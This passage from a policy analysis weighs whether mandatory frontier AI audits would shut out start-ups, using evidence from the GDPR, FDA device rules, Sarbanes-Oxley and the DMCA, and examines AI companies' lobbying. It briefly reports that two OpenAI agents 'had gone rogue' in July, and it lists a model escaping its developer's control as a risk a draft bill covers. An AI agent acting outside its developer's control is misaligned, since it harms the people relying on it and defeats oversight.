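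Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate the damage. Suppose each had 100 deals a month and the law moved ten of them from Europe to America. Europe would then have 90 deals and America 110, so Europe would have 18% fewer than America after losing only 10% of its own. The researchers found a similar drop when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so a shift to America is probably not the whole explanation. A later study, Jin, Leccese and colleagues' *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), found that in the European industries that rely most on data, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to other industries.

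This matters for AI because start-ups that challenge the incumbents depend on investors. One reason the study suggests for investors' hesitation is that national authorities could differ on what counted as compliance. American AI developers faced similar confusion over the unpublished White House framework. But the GDPR covered almost every young company with customer data, whereas most AI proposals would audit only a few large companies.

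Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report the most dramatic figures, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

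Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the exits. Google was then removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. The study's comparison with other countries does not settle which explanation is right. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. This fits the GDPR explanation, but it could also reflect Google's removal of apps that broke its privacy rules.

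The evidence on new apps is stronger. Entry fell by about half in Apple's store too, so Google's purge cannot be the only reason. But the decline began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating it, or something else may have discouraged them.

Many apps are cheap to make, so a compliance bill of a few thousand dollars could easily drive one off the market, but it would not stop anyone from training a frontier model. The closest AI equivalent is the ten-person start-up, which most proposals exempt from audits. However, Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps. This should worry supporters of AI rules. If it is as hard to predict which AI start-ups will succeed as it is for apps, a rule that discouraged many start-ups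 would probably stop some future competitors of the incumbents.

Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes a study of 61 countries with the result closest to the critics' prediction. Firms that did much of their business in EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline.

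### Mid-sized firms spend the largest share on compliance

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang found that firms with about 500 employees spend a 47% larger share of their wages on compliance than the smallest firms do, and an 18% larger share than the largest firms. If the largest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, the mid-sized ones would spend 1.18% and the smallest about 0.8%. If compliance costs were mostly fixed, the smallest firms would instead spend the largest share of their budgets on them.

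Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic explain how they measured this in an earlier version, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation and combined the ratings with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.3% to 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

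They attribute the pattern to two causes. Legislators exempt small firms from many rules, which keeps their costs down, and large firms can give the work to specialists who do it more efficiently. Firms in the middle have lost the exemptions but don't yet have the specialists. The researchers found no evidence that inspectors are more lenient with small firms.

This supports the defenders' claim that exemptions work and the worry about AI start-ups that are just big enough to need an audit. But the 18% gap is much smaller than the one a flat fee would produce. A $10 million audit would take ten times as large a share of the development budget at the FRONTIER Act's middle-tier spending threshold as at its top-tier threshold. In dollars, most American regulation evidently costs big firms more than small ones. An AI audit might too, but critics can reasonably ask for proof.

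The study also omits some costs that matter to newcomers. It covers only existing firms, so it cannot count companies that never started because of regulation, and it does not separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. It excludes payments to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. According to industry surveys, these make up only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, but the share might be far higher for a small AI developer that had to hire an outside auditor.

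### Companies that stay small to avoid a rule

Exemptions can also discourage growth. In France, many labor rules, including the duty to set up a works council, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. An unusually large number of French firms stay just below that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

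An earlier version of *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* found, however, that the threshold mainly benefited small firms. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost somewhat less. The total loss was below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely, but above 5% if they could not fall.

That supports the argument that thresholds protect small AI developers from incumbents. But thresholds also lead some promising small firms to stop growing. This problem may be smaller for AI than in France, because the owner of a profitable 49-person business can keep it that size for decades, whereas investors in an AI start-up expect it to grow quickly.

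After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and to have an outside auditor examine those controls too. Companies with less than $75 million in stock held by outside investors repeatedly got more time to comply, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's examination.

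In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found that the rule made reported earnings more conservative but, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies below the line invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay there. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu used companies' tendency to cluster just below such thresholds to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. They also concluded that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American public companies.

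These studies show that an outside audit can be expensive for a small company and that some companies will make an effort to avoid one. They show less about competition, because a company can avoid Sarbanes-Oxley by staying private and still sell the same products. Staying private would not exempt an AI developer from an audit of its models.

### Who waits longest for approval

When products need approval before sale, the first company to introduce a new kind of product can be at a disadvantage to those that follow. Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied approvals of high-risk medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first device of a new type took 34% longer to win approval than the next, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device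 to market.

The delay came largely from the lack of agreed tests for a new product category and had little to do with how novel the technology was. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, the FDA first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983. When it put some modified versions into a new category from 1998 onward, those still faced a delay, although reviewers had years of experience with the technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance for nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

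For frontier AI, this could work against the incumbents. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would probably be the first to go through any new certification scheme, and would spend months settling with the certifier what evidence was good enough. A later start-up with a similar model would benefit from that work if the certifier published its decisions. A start-up with a new kind of system would have to go first, and Stern's results suggest that small firms avoid going first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

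An incumbent that has applied many times would keep its advantage in dealing with the certifier, but officials can reduce it. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy program, which aims to speed up the development of promising drugs, shortened clinical development by 23% without making the drugs less safe, and that it helped less experienced firms most. An AI regulator might get similar results by advising newcomers early, though a drug company knows which disease it is trying to treat, and an AI developer may not have such a specific goal.

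Europe leaves much of its medical device certification to organizations called notified bodies, which manufacturers choose and pay, much as AI developers would hire an IVO. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026), a review of research, reports a median wait of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. The European Commission's own evaluation found the process too complex and costly. Azamatov and colleagues conclude that the demand for evidence does less to slow growth in general than to limit which firms can make the most heavily regulated devices.

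A choice of private certifiers does not guarantee quick or cheap certificates, though the theory of regulatory markets might suggest otherwise. Strict new device rules increased demand for certification, and the notified bodies struggled to keep up. From February 2027, they will have to meet maximum deadlines and publish how long their assessments take and how much they cost.

### Devices that lost their legal shield

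American medical device law also comes very close to trading legal protection for oversight. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. High-risk devices, in Class III, usually need clinical evidence and full approval, and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this approval blocks many state-law suits. Class II devices go through a lighter review, and in the 1990s many of them also had substantial legal protection. Class I devices generally need only registration and get no such protection.

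In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class, comparing them with similar types that stayed in the same class. The costs in the table come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of FDA process before | $75 million | $24 million |
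| Oversight after | Lighter review, $24 million | Registration |
| Legal protection | Kept | Lost |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Established firms expanding into the device type | Up fivefold | No change |
| Serious injuries and deaths reported | No significant change | Fell |

The last column is the most relevant to AI. More newcomers entered after both the legal shield and the review were removed, which suggests that the review had burdened them more than the shield had helped them. This is probably the best evidence from any industry against the claim that trading protection for oversight helps entrants. The prices of medical procedures that used these devices also fell by 32%, which suggests that competition did increase.

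The first column offers some support for the bargain. When the FDA made review cheaper and companies kept their legal protection, both new and established firms entered the market. The 600% increase is less impressive than it sounds, because it is a rise from about one new firm per device type every ten years to seven, and it rests on only 12 reclassifications. But it fits the view that a bargain's effect on entry depends heavily on the price of oversight.

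Rogers argues that injuries fell because companies without a legal defense had more to fear from lawsuits. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, as the judgment-proof argument predicts. He detected no change in safety when the FDA deregulated another group of devices after companies had already lost the defense.

The safety result may not apply to frontier AI. The devices were established products such as ventilator tubing, whose failures engineers already understood, and the FDA picked them partly because they had caused few injuries. Rogers cautions that easing review early, while people are still discovering what can go wrong, may increase risk. The entry result seems more likely to apply, though challengers in AI spend billions, far more than the $24 million that is a serious obstacle in the device market.

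### Veoh won its case and went bankrupt

Legal protection is worth less to a small company if the company has to spend a lot to prove that it qualifies. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website does not owe damages for infringing files that its users upload if it meets certain conditions, such as removing those files when it learns of them and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Nobody certifies websites in advance, so a site that is sued has to show in court that it complied.

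Universal Music Group sued Veoh, a video-sharing start-up, in 2007, and also sued several of its investors. Veoh argued that the safe harbor protected it, and a federal court agreed in September 2009. Five months later the company announced it was going bankrupt. Its founder, Dmitry Shapiro, blamed the economy and the distraction of the legal battles. An appeals court upheld Veoh's victory in 2011 and again in 2013, after Veoh had gone out of business. Universal did not have to pay Veoh's legal fees.

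YouTube relied on the same safe harbor when Viacom sued it for $1 billion in 2007. Its owner, Google, could pay for seven years of litigation before the two sides settled, whereas Veoh could not afford to keep defending itself under the same law. Veoh might have failed anyway, since it was competing with YouTube during a recession, and without the safe harbor it might also have owed large damages.

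How far this applies to AI depends on what a developer has to prove. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a developer would have needed to show only a valid certificate, which might have spared a small company much of the litigation Veoh went through. The May version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, which would have invited the kind of dispute over evidence that Veoh could not afford. Suing investors could be just as damaging to an AI start-up that depends on them for nearly all its money.

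### Cybersecurity laws that protect careful firms

Several states offer legal protection to businesses that prepare for cyberattacks. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. It gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims over a data breach if the business had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, but Connecticut's blocks only punitive damages.

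Ohio's law scales its requirements to a business's size and resources, so a dental practice does not need a bank's security department. But the business still has to prove that its security program reasonably conformed, which could mean a long dispute between expert witnesses. An auditor's certificate would help, but it would not be conclusive under the law.

There is little evidence on whether these laws helped small firms or large ones. Few reported court decisions have depended on Ohio's defense, and no well-known study compares the number of new firms in states with and without such a law. The laws also referred to security standards that already existed and that many businesses were using, an advantage AI legislation lacks.

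Texas has taken a different approach since September 2025. It protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages over a data breach if they have a suitable security program. Those with fewer than 20 employees need little more than measures such as password rules and staff training. Because the largest companies get no protection, the law cannot give them an advantage over small rivals.

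A legislature regulating AI could copy that, but counting employees would be a poor way to do it, because a laboratory with 200 researchers and $5 billion from investors would qualify as small. A limit based on spending would avoid this problem but would still shield the developers most likely to be unable to pay a court judgment.

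## What the AI companies' own lobbying shows

Critics such as David Sacks treat the largest developers' support for audits as evidence that audits would entrench them, even without measurements of market entry or concentration. They reason that a company presumably would not ask for a rule unless the rule hurt its competitors more than itself.

A large developer's support for a rule is weaker evidence that the rule would shut out start-ups if the developer also often supports rules that wouldn't. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an audit rule would shut out start-ups. If the developer endorses 80% of rules that would and 20% of rules that wouldn't, its support should raise the observer's estimate to 63%. If it endorses 60% of the first group and 50% of the second, the estimate should rise only to 34%. Nobody knows the real figures, but leading developers have supported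 such varied rules that the terms they ask for are probably more informative than their support.

### What each company has asked for

In 2024 Anthropic sought changes to California's SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to handle the matter. Anthropic later supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing and compared frontier AI to aircraft. He said binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take.

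OpenAI's position has shifted further. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government, a direct trade of oversight for legal relief. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for compulsory federal testing. That same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue against requiring government approval before a release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). By late July, after two OpenAI agents had gone rogue, he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026).

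On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed SB 813 and three other California bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledges that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and reconsidered after a jump in AI capabilities. The endorsement is weak evidence about SB 813 because the legislature had already passed the bill, the legal protection had been removed long before, and Newsom signed it that day.

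OpenAI next told the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act that "we can support" independent verification organizations, Lehane said. This was the first time OpenAI had publicly backed a federal law forcing top labs to accept outside safety assessments, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026). Only developers in the bill's top tier would face that requirement, so no start-up would have to meet it.

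Trade associations opposed SB 813, one of them because voluntary audits might become a de facto expectation. Their opposition is only weak evidence that large technology companies didn't expect the bill to entrench them, because trade associations represent members with different interests, and by then the bill offered those members little in return for an audit.

Nvidia has resisted new laws more consistently. In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But Nvidia signed the White House's voluntary commitment on audits in September 2026, so it seems to object mainly to legal requirements. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size and gains when there are more of them, so it has a reason to care about barriers to entry. It also has a reason to oppose any rule that might slow chip sales.

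Campaign spending is just as mixed, with large AI donors funding both opponents and supporters of regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against state AI rules, has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. Its backers include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that Brockman gave his own money, not the company's. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

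### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Several AI safety advocates were appalled because the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and, in places, than Anthropic's own June framework.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act |
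|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | For the largest developers, licensed IVOs |
| Blocking a dangerous model | A choice of methods, with or without a court | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Secretary of Commerce can suspend it |
| State laws displaced | Narrowly, and only for a rigorous federal regime | Disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reports, and suspension of models | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
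| Lawsuits over injuries | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

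The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that criticism and concludes that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, but it credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

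An Anthropic spokesperson initially said the company's draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then conceded that the draft's language on preemption was not precise enough. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down its models (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation somewhere.

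On December 7 Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legislative language. He admitted mistakes in the process and said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). If so, the draft is poor evidence of his personal motives, but it is still good evidence of Anthropic's lobbying, which consists of what its staff give to Congress.

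The draft does not fit well with the accusation that Anthropic is shutting out competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That would be bad for safety, but a start-up could easily afford such an audit. Anthropic seems to have been protecting itself from the government more than from small rivals, and June's export controls on Mythos and Fable had given it a reason to do so.

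### Four possible motives

A developer might support oversight because it believes AI is dangerous, wants an advantage over rivals, prefers one federal rule to fifty state ones, or expects stricter rules if it refuses. Each motive would lead it to ask for somewhat different terms.

| Motive | Thresholds | Preemption | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the risk | Cover any model that could be dangerous | Only if the federal rule is at least as strong | Same tests as closed models |
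| Advantage over rivals | Low enough to catch challengers | Acceptable if costly duties remain | Conditions that open developers cannot meet |
| One federal rule | No strong preference | Broad, and as soon as possible | No strong preference |
| Fear of something stricter | High, with duties close to current practice | Stops states from adding duties later | No strong preference |

The companies' proposals mostly contradict the idea that they want to burden start-ups. Anthropic's framework exempts developers below its revenue and spending thresholds, and Lehane wants requirements only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier.

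OpenAI's blueprint is less reassuring than Lehane's promise because it rejects "unnecessary barriers for startups" without defining the threshold that would protect them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Khan (2026) calls the protection "asserted rather than engineered". She argues that audits and tests before release would still act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier, and the blueprint does not specify who would pay for them.

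High thresholds also don't rule out the possibility that a company wants to burden its large competitors. A law that required every frontier developer to match Anthropic's existing risk reports and outside access would add little work for Anthropic, but a big competitor with a small safety team would have to expand it. That might give Anthropic an advantage over its closest rivals without affecting any start-up.

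OpenAI's preferences are easiest to see in its blueprint's treatment of preemption. Khan finds that the blueprint specifies preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors on which the rest depends. It would displace state laws on the same frontier safety risks, but it does not define "severe risk", the term that determines what developers must evaluate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to test each frontier model before release, but it could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the tests were not finished by a deadline.

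Khan's main worry is that Congress would displace state law before the federal replacement was ready. If Congress displaced SB 53 in 2027 and CAISI needed until 2030 to develop its tests, developers would spend three years with neither the state law nor a working federal replacement. Large and small developers would both benefit from the gap, so it would not be a barrier to entry.

OpenAI could have made preemption wait until the tests were ready. Its choice not to fits a desire for one federal rule better than an overriding concern about danger. Anthropic's June framework came closer to making preemption wait by opposing it without a rigorous federal regime, and so did *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). One innocent explanation for the imbalance in OpenAI's blueprint is that lawyers know how to write a clause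 that overrides a state law, while researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a developer could lose control of a model. The blueprint also calls for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor.

OpenAI has openly called for uniform AI laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urged states to copy one another's laws until Congress adopted a national standard, a strategy he calls reverse federalism. He warned that a patchwork of laws would divert resources from safety, especially at start-ups. He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, which would keep a state from adopting a more demanding test of its own.

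Fear of stricter rules explains Anthropic's October draft fairly well. State legislators were preparing tougher bills, and the draft would have stopped them from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened it. Cimino's account suggests that the need for votes explains the draft instead. Both explanations could be true, since a bargain that wins over reluctant legislators may also suit the company that drafts it.

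Even people who want federal oversight can see preemption as a serious drawback. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

Neither company has asked for the conditions that would most directly exclude open developers, such as a requirement to monitor every copy of a model. Anthropic wants the same tests for open and closed models. Lehane says that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. This is some evidence against the rivalry motive. But applying the same tests to all models could still keep the strongest open ones off the market, and a company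 that expected this would not need to ask for harsher rules.

The timing of OpenAI's shift toward supporting regulation also doesn't show whether it was sincere. Its agents' misbehavior in July gave the company new evidence of danger and made tough legislation more likely, so a sincere company and a merely prudent one would both have become friendlier to regulation that summer. A company's motives would be clearer if it held out for a strong rule when a weaker one was available. Anthropic did the opposite by proposing a draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

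### How companies influence AI policy

A company can shape regulation without supporting or opposing any particular bill. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider and how they think about them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

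The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals too much and others too little. Anthropic's lenient draft resembles those outcomes more than an audit too expensive for start-ups does.

The study predates the leading labs' requests for compulsory federal audits. Its figures count how many experts mentioned each method and don't measure how well the method works. Its 17 interviews also cannot establish that industry captured any particular law, but its categories are useful for analyzing later proposals.

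Khan's analysis presents OpenAI's blueprint as an example of agenda-setting. The blueprint concentrates on catastrophic risks and on AI that speeds up its own development, which moves the discussion toward national security. There, she writes, the government carries most of the burden and incumbents become "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". The blueprint's idea of safety excludes privacy, discrimination and fraud, which create continuing compliance costs for companies that sell AI products. Khan accepts that the narrow focus is defensible, because catastrophes would cause the worst harm.

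OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its measurement methods with the companies it measures. CAISI may have little choice at first, since the developers have the models and most of the expertise. Dickinson says standards come to favor incumbents through a similar process.

The pattern of state laws fits this concern. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies may have blocked whatever would have changed their behavior, or legislators may have preferred requirements already shown to be workable.

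### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

Even a good standard written by an honest legislature could fail if developers controlled the people who applied it. Safeguards against such control can also affect how much an entrant pays for certification.

Anthropic's October draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and SB 813 has a similar rule. This prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but an evaluator that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the developer. If an evaluator charges $2 million a year and expects to keep the contract for five more years, a harsh report could cost it $10 million in future fees, even though no payment depended on its findings.

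Legislators could stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this approach in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody can say how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

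Anthropic proposed something similar in June. Its framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. The October draft's evaluators, by contrast, were self-certified.

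A common fund might help entrants as well. Suppose ten developers with combined revenue of $170 billion a year need assessments that cost $50 million in total. If they split the bill equally, a start-up with $17 million in revenue would pay $5 million. If each paid in proportion to its revenue, the start-up would pay $5,000. Large developers would object to subsidizing a competitor, but the fund would remove most of the fixed cost that critics complain about.

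Under random assignment, however, the same start-up could no longer look for an evaluator that understood its unusual technology. An agency could reduce this problem by letting a developer reject one assignment, or by choosing at random only among evaluators with relevant experience.

Conflict-of-interest rules involve a similar compromise. Anthropic's framework would make evaluators disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment, and it raises the possibility of cooling-off periods for people who change jobs. Disclosure would cost little, but a cooling-off period would be more expensive because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Excluding them for two years would make evaluators more independent but also scarcer, and the resulting price increase would affect a start-up more than OpenAI.

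The government could also assess the labs itself. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, this might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. Anthropic calls a government evaluator the ideal in the long run. A public agency doesn't need to win clients, though it may favor companies on good terms with the president. In its framework, Anthropic therefore asks for the same standards for all equally capable models and for quick court review.

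If private assessors do the work, the government needs a way to remove bad ones. ARI wants the government to approve every private assessor and keep the authority to act when one fails. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department license IVOs and revoke their licenses, whereas Anthropic's draft would not license evaluators. Officials could find a careless IVO before a disaster by repeating some assessments, chosen at random. If they repeated one in ten, an IVO that did ten assessments a year would have a 65% chance of at least one recheck that year.

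Revocation is harder to threaten when there are few other IVOs. Suppose three IVOs serve three developers each. If the government closed one, the other two would each have to take on 50% more clients, on average, with the same small pool of experts. Officials might tolerate a mediocre IVO instead. They could punish it more easily if they could also fine it, or bar it from taking new clients while its existing ones looked for a replacement.
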